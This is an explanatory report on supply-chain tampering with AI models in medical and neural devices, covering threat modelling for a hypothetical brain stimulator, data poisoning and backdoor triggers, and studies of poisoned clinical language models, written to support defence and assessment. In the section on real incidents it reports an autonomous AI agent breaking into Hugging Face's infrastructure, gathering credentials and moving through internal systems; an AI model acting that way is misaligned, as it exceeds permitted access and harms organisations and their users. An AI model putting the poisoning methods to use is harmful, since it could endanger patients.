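# Supply-chain compromise of AI models in medical and neural devices

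## AI models in medical and neural devices, and where they come from

In medicine, a supply-chain compromise of an AI model is tampering that happens before the model reaches the patients and clinicians who depend on it. The model may read a scan, propose a dose of insulin or use brain signals to control the grip of an air-powered glove. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who can alter the training data, the training objective (the quantity to be minimised or maximised in training or in tuning a controller), the training code or the finished weights can change how the device behaves without access to the device itself. The manufacturer may then test, package and sell the model without knowing it was altered.

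Someone has to secure a medical or neural device that contains an AI model, and a regulator or hospital has to judge whether it is secure. They start by establishing what kind of model the device contains and who has handled it. Their work ends in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the device is acceptably safe and secure for its use.

### Three kinds of device

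The most familiar AI medical devices are software that analyses medical images. The software takes a scan and produces a finding, measurement or score, which a clinician can usually check against the scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised approximately 1,450 AI-enabled devices of all kinds by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology. Most came to market through the 510(k) pathway, a review for moderate-risk products in which the maker shows its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

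A language model that supports clinical decisions works on text, such as patient records, clinicians' questions and laboratory results. Not every such tool is a medical device under US law. Congress excluded software that gives recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the basis for them, provided it meets certain other criteria, so a hospital may well use a language model that FDA has never examined. On June 10, 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. Two weeks later, the Californian company UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for software that uses patient-facing language models, which it described as the first of its kind. In UpDoc's example, the software detects that a diabetic patient's blood glucose is out of range and adjusts the insulin within physician-approved limits.

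Many of these products start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others adapt to their own tasks, and the device maker often did not build that model. In an August discussion paper on generative AI devices, FDA (2026) invited comment on how its expectations should apply to a manufacturer that does not control the underlying foundation model (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). MedTech Dive reported in September that both the developer and FDA may have difficulty knowing how a third-party model works.

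Neural devices record electrical activity from the nervous system and act on it. Some contain a decoder, a model that turns brain signals into a command or an estimate of the patient's state. Others are closed-loop stimulators, implants that adjust their stimulation based on the signals they record.

In March 2026 China's regulator approved NEO, the first implanted decoder for movement to go on sale. The coin-sized implant, from the Shanghai company Neuracle, sits on the outer membrane of the brain. Decoding software uses signals from its eight sensors to drive a pneumatic glove, which lets people with spinal cord injuries in the neck grasp objects. *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026) describes it as the first invasive motor interface approved anywhere for routine use outside a trial. ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive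 BCI medical device* (2026) lists the decoding software as part of the approved system, along with the implant, the electrodes and the glove. Three months before the approval, *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025) stated that no implantable brain-computer interface had approval for therapeutic use.

Elsewhere these implants remain in trials. Lampert and colleagues list Neuralink's Link and Synchron's Stentrode under FDA exemptions for investigational devices. Paradromics announced in October 2026 that it could recruit across the United States for an early feasibility study of Connexus, an implant that translates intended speech into digital communication. CorTec's Brain Interchange, which reads and stimulates the brain to help stroke patients recover movement, received FDA's Breakthrough designation in April 2026. The designation gives CorTec closer contact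 with reviewers, but the device is still investigational. Alexander reported in June, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, that the most advanced makers were moving from feasibility studies into pivotal trials, the large studies that support an application for approval.

### Thresholds and learned models in approved stimulators

Whether a stimulator contains a learned model matters a good deal to its security, because a device without one has no weights to tamper with. Nobody seems to have published a count of approved devices by type of controller, so the only way to get an answer is to go through them. At least three closed-loop brain stimulators have approval in the United States or Europe. (Closed-loop stimulators for the spinal cord are a separate group, and this count leaves them out.)

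The NeuroPace RNS System treats epilepsy by detecting abnormal activity near the place where seizures start and responding with short bursts of current. *Closed-loop Neurostimulation* (2014) describes three detection tools in the implant: one detects spikes and rhythms in chosen frequency ranges, the line-length tool measures the length of the signal's trace, and the area tool measures the area under it. The physician selects the settings for each patient. Surgeons have implanted the device in more than 5,000 patients, according to *Reconstructing signal during brain stimulation with Stim-BERT* (2025), so the "pre-clinic" label in Lampert and colleagues' table must be wrong.

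Medtronic's stimulator treats Parkinson's disease by deep brain stimulation, which delivers current through electrodes deep in the brain. Medtronic (2025) announced FDA approval of an adaptive version in February 2025. Marks explained for the University of California, San Francisco, that the approval covers two algorithms, one fast and one slow. Both follow beta activity, a rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second that tends to strengthen with symptoms. The fast algorithm raises stimulation quickly when beta activity crosses a single threshold. The slow one keeps beta activity between an upper and a lower threshold as medication takes effect and wears off. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, which documents the pivotal trial, reports that in the slow mode a clinician can set the onset duration between 1.2 and 2 seconds, so that a brief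 fluctuation does not change the stimulation.

Newronika received European certification in July 2026 for a third system, αDBS, also for Parkinson's disease (Newronika, 2026). The company says the system adjusts stimulation "according to patient-specific adaptive therapy settings", which fits a programmed rule but does not exclude a learned model. Of the three stimulators, two use programmed rules and none is confirmed to use a learned controller. This agrees with a broader statement in *Deep Learning Model Predictive Control for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Steffen and Cannon, 2025) that closed-loop deep brain stimulation in patients had used only simple control rules until then.

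To change how a threshold device behaves, an attacker would have to target the threshold values, the code that applies them or the software clinicians use to set them. These are still worth protecting. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025), a study of eight patients on the commercial dual-threshold system, clinicians had trouble choosing thresholds, and electrical artefacts made the device adapt wrongly, even though no attacker was involved. But a threshold is a single number that a clinician can read on a screen and compare with the patient's notes, which nobody can do with a network's weights.

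Researchers have already trained a model on recordings from NeuroPace implants to fill in the signal lost while the device stimulates. The company's archive now holds more than 17 million records. *Using vision transformers for electrographic seizure classification to aid physician review* (2025) describes another model, built on data from 274 patients, that classifies recordings to help physicians review them. Neither model controls the stimulator, but a tampered classifier could mislead the person who chooses the detector's settings. A security assessment should therefore cover the reviewing software as well as the implant.

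### The path from recording to implant

Steffen and Cannon's work illustrates how a learned controller can be built, although they ran theirs only in simulation. They trained a neural network to predict beta activity a tenth of a second ahead and used the predictions to choose the next level of stimulation.

The data came from four patients who had surgery at two London hospitals. Staff recorded each patient at rest for 15 to 30 minutes with stimulation off, so the researchers applied a mathematical model of stimulation's damping effect to the signals. The training data therefore combined patient recordings with simulation, and an error in either would have reached the network. Nobody had to label the data, because the correct answer for each prediction was the next part of the recording. An image model usually needs people to attach a diagnosis or an outline to each scan, so more people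 handle its data.

Pre-training used 100,000 samples from three of the patients. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller and more specific dataset, used 32,000 samples from the fourth. Even without the fourth patient's data, the pre-trained network suppressed excess beta activity at least 20% better on average than the simple controllers that doctors have tried in patients, across 50 simulations of 15 seconds each. If that carried over to real patients, a manufacturer could reasonably start every patient from one pre-trained network, and tampering with that network could then affect all of them.

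The controller also has an objective of its own. At each moment it weighs two costs,

φ(beta activity above the threshold) + R × (stimulation)²

where φ is a penalty that grows with the excess and R is a fixed number that sets the price of stimulating. It then picks the stimulation that makes the total over the coming steps as small as possible. A larger R means weaker treatment, and a lower threshold means more stimulation, so a person who could edit either figure would change the therapy with the data and the weights untouched. Steffen and Cannon rely for safety on a maximum level of stimulation, which a clinician determines for each patient, and on a limit to how fast the level may change. In their program these limits are part of the same calculation that chooses the stimulation. They would form a safety envelope, meaning fixed limits on what the device may do, if a part of the device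 separate from the model enforced them.

A commercial product has a longer supply chain with more organisations. The table shows a typical one, though a particular device may skip a step or combine two.

| Step | What happens | Who handles the model or its data |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Staff record scans, notes or brain signals | Hospitals, research teams, storage providers |
| Labelling | People attach the right answer to each example | Clinicians, hired annotators |
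| Pre-training | A developer trains a general model | AI company or university; authors of the training software |
| Download | The device maker fetches the weights | Host of the model repository; the maker's engineers |
| Fine-tuning | The maker trains the model further for its own task | The maker, contractors, cloud provider |
| Conversion | Engineers compress the weights and translate them for the device's chip | Firmware team; supplier of the chip and its software tools |
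| Release | A factory loads the software, and carriers deliver the device | Contract manufacturer, distributor, hospital |
| Update | The maker sends new software or weights to devices in use | The maker, operator of the update server, clinic |

Converting a model for the device is an easy step to overlook. Steffen and Cannon ran their controller in Python with a commercial optimisation program, a setup that an implant with little power and memory could not run. To fit a network onto a small chip, engineers commonly round its weights to fewer digits and pass it through the chip supplier's software, so the file in the patient's device differs from the one the data scientists tested.

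Updates expose a device to its supply chain again after the sale. A maker can describe future changes in a plan and, once the FDA approves the plan, make them without a new submission. If the device uses a foundation model, the model's supplier may also update its technology after the device is on the market, according to the National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*.

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data, code and weights came from and who changed them. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their suppliers, and it can include models and datasets.

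### The terms for tampering, with an example

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the finished weights.

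Suppose, with invented figures, that a company trains a model on 10,000 chest X-rays to tell pneumonia from clear lungs. Somebody has added a trigger, a small white square in the corner, to 100 of the pneumonia images (1% of the data) and relabelled them "clear". The company tests the model on 1,000 ordinary images and it classifies 950 correctly, so its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, is 95%. A model trained on the unaltered data might have classified 952 correctly, a difference too small for anyone to investigate.

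Suppose we add the square to 200 new pneumonia images and the model calls 180 of them clear. The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker intended, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. If the model calls 14 of the same 200 images clear without the square, it misses 7% of them anyway, and the trigger accounts only for the rise from 7% to 90%. A published success rate without that comparison can overstate the trigger's effect.

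Poisoning can work without a trigger. An attacker could mislabel images from one make of scanner, and the model would perform worse on scans from that make. This would lower clean accuracy, but the company would notice only if its test set included enough of those scans.

### Attacks on a device already in use

Two other kinds of attack often come up alongside supply-chain compromise. An attacker can alter a single input during use, such as a few pixels of one scan, so that an untampered model misreads it, but has to repeat the work for the next patient. An attacker can also break into a device by radio. Clinicians switch between Medtronic's two algorithms over Bluetooth, and any such link needs protection against unauthorized commands. This attacker has to reach each device, or the equipment that programs it, whereas a model altered before release arrives in every unit the maker ships.

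Supply-chain attacks can overlap with attacks on a device in use. A backdoor planted in training does nothing until its trigger appears in an input, so someone may have to supply the trigger while the device is in use, unless it occurs naturally. A wireless update can also carry tampered weights. A runtime monitor, which checks a model's inputs, internal activity or outputs during use, may therefore catch some supply-chain attacks as well as altered inputs.

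Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, treat the supply chain of neural devices as a distinct threat. They warn that an adversary may tamper with hardware or software at any point from design through firmware loading to shipping and storage, and again during a routine update. Their documented supply-chain cases come from ordinary electronics. Intelligence agencies intercepted network equipment in transit and fitted it with monitoring hardware, and a widely used contactless access card turned out to contain a backdoor. These incidents show that people tamper with products on the way to the customer, but not that anyone has yet tampered with the AI model in a medical device.

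## Drawing up the threat model

A threat model sets out who might attack a device, how they could gain access to it and what the attack would do to the patient. FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 3, 2026) places threat modelling before the risk assessment. Its recommendations are not binding on their own, but they cover devices without a network connection and devices still in clinical trials, which include most implanted brain-computer interfaces.

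The team lists, in this order, what it must protect, the possible attackers, the access each attacker has, and the entry points this access opens. It then works out the harm to the patient and rates each threat. A team that starts with the entry points can easily list only the ones it already defends.

The example here is a hypothetical implanted stimulator for Parkinson's disease, used by 2,000 patients. Its maker downloaded a public model of brain signals and fine-tuned it into a decoder, using recordings from patients in its own trial. The decoder sets the stimulation current once a second, between 0 and 5 mA. Updates, including new model weights, reach the implant through a tablet in the clinic.

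FDA uses the term "medical device system" for the device and the systems it connects to, such as hospital networks and update servers. The definition covers the tablet and the server behind it. A team that set its boundary by this definition alone would leave out the website that hosted the public model, because that website never connects to the implant. FDA has a separate chapter on third-party software components, and the team would do well to treat the public model and the recordings behind it as such components.

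### What must be protected

FDA's guidance has five security objectives, which the trade magazine 24x7 lists as authenticity (including integrity), authorization, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updating. *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2020) uses the traditional objectives of integrity, confidentiality and availability, and adds the patient's physical, psychiatric and psychological safety.

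López Bernal and colleagues quote a definition in which information has integrity if it has stayed unaltered since its source produced it. A decoder trained on poisoned recordings meets this definition because nobody changed the file after training, yet it does what the attacker wanted. The team therefore has to protect the inputs used to produce the weights as well as the weights themselves.

For the invented stimulator the list would include:

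- the treatment, meaning a current that suits the patient at that moment
- the weights in each of their forms: the public model, the fine-tuned decoder, the version converted for the chip and the copy in the implant
- the recordings used for fine-tuning, and the public recordings behind the original model
- the training objective, the training code and the conversion software
- the cryptographic key with which the maker signs updates
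- each patient's settings and stored brain signals
- the ability to update the implant, and to go back to an earlier version

The last item matters more in an implant than in most products. In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) write that such implants must run for 12 to 15 years without anyone touching them, and that a disabled one may need surgery. They recommend that every update include a way to roll back to a stable version.

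### Attackers and the access they have

Published threat models assume quite different attackers. Schroder and colleagues model an average patient and expect low-skill, opportunistic attackers. They accept that a prominent patient would face more targeted attacks and that state-backed groups could develop threats their model does not cover.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the attacker is an insider whose ordinary job involves adding to training data. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators all do this. The insider knows roughly what kind of model the hospital uses but cannot touch its code, its training computers or the deployed system. The motives considered include harming a particular group of patients, sabotaging an institution,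 gaining an advantage over a competitor and making money.

The stimulator's threat model should include both kinds of attacker, along with some that neither group focuses on. A stranger can publish brain recordings or propose changes to the public model. A research coordinator at a trial hospital can add recordings or relabel them. An engineer at the manufacturer can access the training code, the objective and the finished weights. Someone who steals a clinic tablet and a clinician's password can reach that clinic's patients.

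Schroder and colleagues classify access using four types from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an international standard for rating security flaws. The types are physical access, local access through a directly connected or paired device, access from the same local network, and access from anywhere over a wider network. The tablet thief has local access. The stranger with the recordings has none of the four because they never connect to the implant, so the team needs a fifth type for access to the model before delivery.

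Supplying a backdoor's trigger requires a separate kind of access. Bagley and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sent radio signals through walls, from about three metres away, into the electrode wires of headsets that record brain activity from the scalp. The equipment recorded the signals as brain activity. Bagley and colleagues expect such spoofing to be harder with an implant because of its position.

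An attacker might not need to send anything if the trigger is a pattern that brains sometimes produce. The stimulator's decoder makes one decision per second, or 86,400 a day. A pattern that occurs by chance in one second out of a million would appear about once every 12 days in each patient, and about 170 times a day across all 2,000 patients. The attacker could not control when the pattern appeared or in which patient.

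### Eight scenarios from health care

Abtahi and colleagues listed attackers and also wrote eight complete attack scenarios. They reviewed research published between 2019 and 2025, chose 41 studies for their experimental rigour and relevance to health care, and collected the reported success rates and numbers of poisoned samples. They then applied these results to how hospitals collect data, retrain models and buy software. The experiments in these studies took place in laboratories, and many used standard collections of everyday images or text. The scenarios are hypothetical, and Abtahi and colleagues state that they are not documented incidents.

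| Target | What the attacker does | Assumed attacker | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a million, so that the model misses cases in one group of patients | Insider with access to the image archive | 6 to 12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model | Adds 100 to 200 biased examples to the feedback used for tuning | Insider with access to the feedback | 6 to 12 months | Medium |
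| Operating-room scheduler | Feeds in false feedback that favours certain providers | Insider with system access | 3 to 6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model trained jointly by 20 to 50 sites | Sends poisoned updates from one site | A compromised institution | More than a year | Medium |
| Models trained on patient records | Sends 200 to 500 fake patients with scripted histories to clinics | A coordinated group | More than a year, or never | Low |
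| Organ allocation | Alters 500 to 1,000 historical records | Insider at the allocation network | 3 to 5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | Alters 300 to 500 records from past crises | Insider with access to those records | More than a year | Low |
| Commercial foundation model | Poisons 1,000 to 2,000 samples at the vendor, which reach 50 to 200 institutions | State, vendor insider or competitor | More than a year | Medium |

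The detection times are expert judgement and were not measured by planting a backdoor in a hospital. The figures also differ within the paper. For crisis triage, the summary table gives more than a year, while the text gives 6 to 12 months after the crisis. The figures are best read as an argument that poisoned models would go unnoticed for a long time because their errors look like familiar problems. For example, a poisoned detector that misses pneumonia in one group of patients looks like a model with an ordinary bias. Abtahi and colleagues propose shortening the delay by comparing the outputs of several different models, but they have not yet tested this.

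Abtahi and colleagues reserve "high" confidence for scenarios with direct support from experiments relevant to health care. None of the eight gets it.

The foundation-model scenario is the closest to the invented stimulator, but it does not fit the paper's general attacker. The insider in the other scenarios mostly works within an ordinary job, whereas this attacker compromises the vendor's training process, which the general model rules out. Abtahi and colleagues base the scenario on one study of backdoors that persist while a model goes on learning, and on the documented SolarWinds attack, in which intruders altered a vendor's ordinary network software before it went out to thousands of organisations. The scenario therefore has decent support for the claim that someone could get into a vendor, but rather less for the claim that a backdoor would survive each hospital's fine-tuning of a medical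 model.

### Entry points in a neural device

Schroder and colleagues largely set aside physical attacks, because an implanted device is out of reach, and concentrate on network paths. They advise makers of implants that can connect to a network to deal with the network risks first. Their seven risks are unencrypted stored data, an invalid update, a malicious update, interception of data, unauthorized changes to settings, unauthorized access, and needless exposure to wireless attack. The malicious update would arrive through a companion device such as a phone, which in the invented stimulator is the clinic tablet.

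Training data and weights are not among the seven. The attacks on machine learning that Schroder and colleagues discuss are misleading inputs to an untampered model, which they call the main machine-learning risk until implants can run more AI themselves. The invented stimulator already runs its decoder in the implant, so that assumption does not apply to it.

Their chief protection for updates is an integrity check at download, transfer and installation. This would stop a thief from loading altered weights onto the tablet. It would not detect weights that were poisoned before the maker signed them, because it only confirms that the implant received the file the maker sent.

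Bagley and colleagues, writing in July 2026, also count hardware and firmware as entry points, since an implant that is hard to reach inside a skull was easy to reach in a warehouse. They divide attacks on the model by stage:

- attacks during training, through poisoned data, backdoors or altered weights
- attacks on the surrounding pipeline, such as the registry that supplies new model versions or the process that retrains a decoder for each patient
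- attacks through the input while the device is in use
- attacks that extract private information from the model

Bagley and colleagues explain that developers of neural devices depend on outside material because reliably labelled brain recordings are expensive. This gives teams without a neuroscience background a strong incentive to use public datasets, ready-made processing software and pre-trained models. The paper names LaBraM (Large Brain Model) as a prominent public checkpoint, or saved set of weights. It cites experiments in which researchers poisoned public scalp recordings and the backdoor took effect only after another user had adapted the model to a new person. Its evidence for direct changes to weights, and for backdoors inserted by conversion software, comes from other fields.

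The two papers disagree less than their lists suggest. A low-skill attacker looking for an easy target would go for a badly protected radio link, so Schroder and colleagues are right to put it first for that attacker. Poisoning a public dataset takes more patience and knowledge, but it can reach every patient. The survey gives a long list of entry points without ranking them, so a team that used it alone would not know which to address first.

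General taxonomies help find gaps in the list. AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues techniques against AI systems by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step. Neither is specific to medical devices. López Bernal and colleagues follow a signal from the brain to the application and back, which suits a neural device better. However, the 15 attacks they define in 2020 have no separate entry for poisoned training data.

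Based on both papers, the stimulator's entry points are the public recordings, the public model, the maker's own recordings, the training and conversion code, the signing key and update server, the clinic tablet, and the implant before surgery.

### The record of real incidents

Of these entry points, packages of shared code have the longest record of real attacks. Bagley and colleagues cite several compromises of npm and PyPI, the public registries from which programmers download JavaScript and Python packages, and the backdoor in xz-utils, a widely used compression tool. They also report many malicious software images on Docker Hub, a public registry of ready-to-run software. A maker who trains a decoder with Python may download dozens of packages, and any one of them could alter the model while it trains.

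Hugging Face, which hosts a very large collection of public models and datasets, has also suffered a serious breach. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion into part of its production infrastructure. An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the intrusion from start to finish. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its models were involved, according to Fortune (2026).

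According to Hugging Face, as reported by Quartz (2026), the intrusion began in a data-processing pipeline, where two vulnerabilities let an agent run its own code. The agent then gained control of a machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Modal Labs, another technology company, also reported that OpenAI's agent had gained access to its systems.

Hugging Face acknowledged that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but it found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later reported no unauthorized change to its code and no unauthorized package in its software supply chain. Dubach cautions that these findings cover only the machines and logs the company examined. Finding no unauthorized package does not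 prove that the intruder was unable to plant one.

This is a documented break-in at the kind of site that hosts the stimulator maker's public model, though no model is known to have been changed. If the maker kept a copy from before July 2026, it can compare that copy with the current one. The breach also adds a new attacker to the list, an AI agent that breaks into a repository with no interest in any patient. This agent resembles neither the opportunist described by Schroder and colleagues nor the hospital insider described by Abtahi and colleagues.

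None of the works cited here reports a confirmed case of a tampered AI model in a medical device in use. This finding rests mainly on two reviews. Abtahi and colleagues searched the research literature and present no real case, and the supply-chain incidents that Bagley and colleagues describe come from general computing and electronics. The finding does not draw on a search of FDA's recall and adverse-event records or of government security advisories, which might hold a case that no researcher has written up. A device could also contain a tampered model that no one has noticed.

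### Harm to the patient

According to Schroder and colleagues, an attack on a neural device could steal or destroy data, disable the device, cause unwanted movement or stimulation, or garble vision or speech in devices that process them. The team can be more specific about the stimulator because the decoder's only output is a current between 0 and 5 mA.

Too little current lets tremor and stiffness return, and the patient may fall. Too much can cause involuntary movements or slurred speech. A value inside the permitted range can still be wrong for a particular patient. Someone who does well on 2 mA should not get 5 mA, even though the specification allows it.

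How long a treatment error lasts matters as much as how large it is. If each decision depends only on the latest second of signal, a trigger that appears once changes one second of treatment, and the patient may feel nothing. To cause lasting harm, the attacker needs a trigger that persists or a model that is wrong without any trigger. The decoder makes 3,600 decisions an hour, and a model that sets treatment slightly too low in most of them would leave the patient undertreated all day.

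This second kind of harm would be hard to trace because a slow decline looks like Parkinson's disease getting worse, whereas a sudden return of tremor would probably send the patient to the clinic within days. Bagley and colleagues similarly note that if attackers gradually shift a decoder's inputs, staff may recalibrate the device without suspecting an attack, since brain signals change anyway with medication, disease and the state of the electrodes. Abtahi and colleagues estimated times to detection for hospital software, but those estimates cannot simply be applied to implants, and nobody appears to have estimated a time to detection for an implant.

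### Rating exploitability and joining it to safety

A safety engineer uses test results and service records to estimate how often a part will fail, then combines that rate with the chance that the failure injures someone and the severity of the injury. Suppose a memory fault drives the stimulator to 5 mA once every 100,000 years of use. With 2,000 patients, the maker should expect one such fault about every 50 years.

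The same method does not work for an attack. There is no known case of a tampered decoder in an implant, so the observed rate is zero, and the calculated risk is also zero however severe the injury. Attackers also choose when to attack and target the weakest point. A fault in one implant does not affect the other 1,999, but a backdoor in the shared weights is present in all 2,000 from the day of release.

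Security assessors therefore rate exploitability, which is how easily someone could carry out the attack given the access, skill and knowledge it requires. According to Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, FDA has also shifted its emphasis from the probability that a risk will occur to exploitability. Censinet writes that manufacturers "must" make this shift, which is too strong for nonbinding guidance. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) writes more carefully that FDA recommends design controls that make a device harder to exploit and so reduce the associated risk of patient harm.

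The two ratings join at the point where the attack has succeeded. Written out, the safety engineer's calculation is

chance of the fault × chance that the fault causes injury, weighed against severity

and for an attack only the first term changes:

exploitability, combined with the chance that the altered output causes injury, weighed against severity

The security team supplies the first part, exploitability. Clinicians and safety engineers supply the rest, assuming the attack succeeds. They know what 5 mA for ten minutes does to a patient, and the effect is the same whether a memory fault or a poisoned model produced the current. Exploitability is a grade, not a probability, so the team combines the parts in a grid instead of multiplying them.

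The grades below are illustrative judgements for the invented stimulator. "High" means the attack needs only access that the public or many employees have. "Medium" means it needs one privileged position or one stolen set of credentials. "Low" means it needs several of these or physical access to each device.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | Patients within reach | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
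| Public recordings | To publish recordings that the public model's developers then use | All 2,000 | High |
| Maker's own recordings | A routine job at a trial hospital | All 2,000 | High |
| Public model's weights | A maintainer's account or the repository's credentials | All 2,000 | Medium |
| Training or conversion code | The account of one package's maintainer, or an engineer's job | All 2,000 | Medium |
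| Clinic tablet | The tablet and a clinician's password | One clinic's patients | Medium |
| Update server | Control of the server and the signing key | All 2,000 | Low |
| Implant before surgery | Physical access to each unit | One per attempt | Low |

The table has no severity column because the worst case is the same in every row, a wrong current of up to 5 mA for as long as the attacker can sustain it. The order of work therefore depends on exploitability and the number of patients, which puts the two sources of recordings first. Under Schroder and colleagues' advice, the team would have started with the tablet. But "high" exploitability here means only that an attack is easy to attempt. The experiments that Bagley and colleagues cite used scalp recordings, so whether a few poisoned files would give an attacker useful control over an implanted stimulator has to be judged from the evidence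 on training data.

Grading each row by itself can make the device look safer than it is. Bagley and colleagues warn that attackers combine methods, and that a stolen credential may let them forge the proof of authenticity that the supply chain relies on. An intruder who reaches the signing key through an engineer's account needs one break-in instead of the two assumed in the table, so the update server's rating rises to "medium".

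The team also has to repeat the safety analysis after choosing its controls. A password on the clinic tablet makes the tablet harder to exploit, but it could lock out an emergency doctor who needs to turn the stimulator down. A per-patient current limit enforced outside the decoder reduces the harm from too much stimulation in every row, but it doesn't protect a patient who gets too little.

*FDA finalizes 2026 premarket cybersecurity guidance* (2026), a summary by the security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber, advises makers to trace the threat model to the design controls and the security risk file. For the hospital recordings in the table, the entry would name the control, perhaps a log of who added or relabelled each file, and the test that shows it works. The team could test it by poisoning a copy of its own data and checking whether the reviewers find the altered files.

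## Judging the training data of diagnostic and clinical language models

The threat model for the hypothetical stimulator put the sources of training data first, and the same reasoning applies to software that reads scans or clinical notes. The experiments described here were all done in the laboratory on public images, web text or recorded patient notes, and none used a medical device.

An assessor needs to know how much poisoned data an attack requires, because that determines how much data to review. If an attacker has to poison 1% of a collection, a reviewer who checks 299 records at random has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned record, however large the collection is. If 250 poisoned records are enough for a collection of any size, the number of records the reviewer must check for the same chance grows with the collection.

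### How a few altered examples change a model

In the earlier example, somebody marked 100 of the 10,000 chest X-rays with a white square and relabelled them. The training program runs the model on a small batch of images at a time. After each batch, it compares the model's predictions with the labels and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The model soon learns the ordinary signs of pneumonia, because the labels on the other 9,900 images are consistent with them. Its predictions still don't match the labels on the 100 altered images, which show pneumonia but are labeled "clear". These images all contain the square, so any adjustment that links the square to "clear" reduces the error on all of them. The ordinary images contain no square, so nothing in them leads the model to undo that adjustment.

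A much simplified model makes this exact. Suppose it computes

score for "clear" = evidence from the lungs + v × s

where s is 1 if the square is present and 0 if it is not, and the weight v is how much the square counts. After a batch of B images, a standard training rule changes v by

(η / B) × the sum over the batch of s × (label − prediction)

where η is the size of each step, the label is 1 for "clear" and 0 for pneumonia, and the prediction is the model's estimated probability of "clear". Every image without the square has s = 0 and adds nothing. Over one pass through the data, the total push on v is therefore (η / B) × the number of poisoned images × their average error. The size of the collection does not appear in it.

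Real networks don't reserve one weight for the square, and many training programs shrink all weights a little at every step, which works against a rare pattern. The number of exposures also depends on the number of passes through the data. Abtahi and colleagues point out that with three to five passes, 250 poisoned samples give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures. A company that trains for a fixed number of steps would use each poisoned image less often as the collection grew.

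Poisoning usually changes clean accuracy little, as the formula suggests. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in simple classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing had attack success rates of 96.7% to 100%, and clean accuracy on the digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. But these experiments poisoned at least 5% of the data, and clean performance can be less stable in larger models. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5, a general model that takes images and text. Image triggers that had worked poorly at 1% poisoning all worked well at about 5%, but performance on clean inputs then varied noticeably from one trigger to another.

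### Poisoned medical text

Unlike poisoning with a trigger, poisoning without one competes with the clean data. If an attacker adds articles claiming that a safe drug is dangerous, the model is also trained on all the accurate articles about that drug.

Alber and colleagues tested data poisoning in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises the study for a US patient-safety agency. They used The Pile, a public collection of text often used to train language models. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write plausible misinformation, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one field with it. The resulting models gave more wrong answers on the targeted topics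 and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

When the researchers lowered the share of training data they replaced to 0.001%, over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information, TechSpot reports. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, instead gives a 4.8% rise in harmful completions at that level. Both figures may be right, if the 7% is a total and the 4.8% is a rise over an unpoisoned model, but only the rise would measure the effect of the poisoning.

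The poisoned models scored about as well as the control models on all five medical benchmarks, so a maker that relied on benchmark scores would have accepted them. Changing the prompts and further training on instructions did not repair the poisoned models.

Alber and colleagues proposed a filter that picks out medical phrases in the model's answers and checks them against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. According to the review, the filter has a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 81.3%, so it misses about 8 in 100 harmful passages, and about 19 in 100 of its alarms are false. (The review's combined F1 score of 85.7% doesn't quite match the 86.3% calculated from those two figures.) The filter does not clean the training data, and it depends on the knowledge graph being right and up to date.

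A device maker is more likely to fine-tune a model than to train one from scratch. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several language models on 1,000 discharge notes from real intensive-care patients and tested them on 200 more. They prepared a normal and a harmful answer for each note. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended a Covid-19 vaccine for 99.5% of the test patients after fine-tuning on the normal answers and for 20.4% after fine-tuning on the harmful ones. The share of patients for whom it recommended a dangerous drug combination rose from 0.5% to 60.2%.

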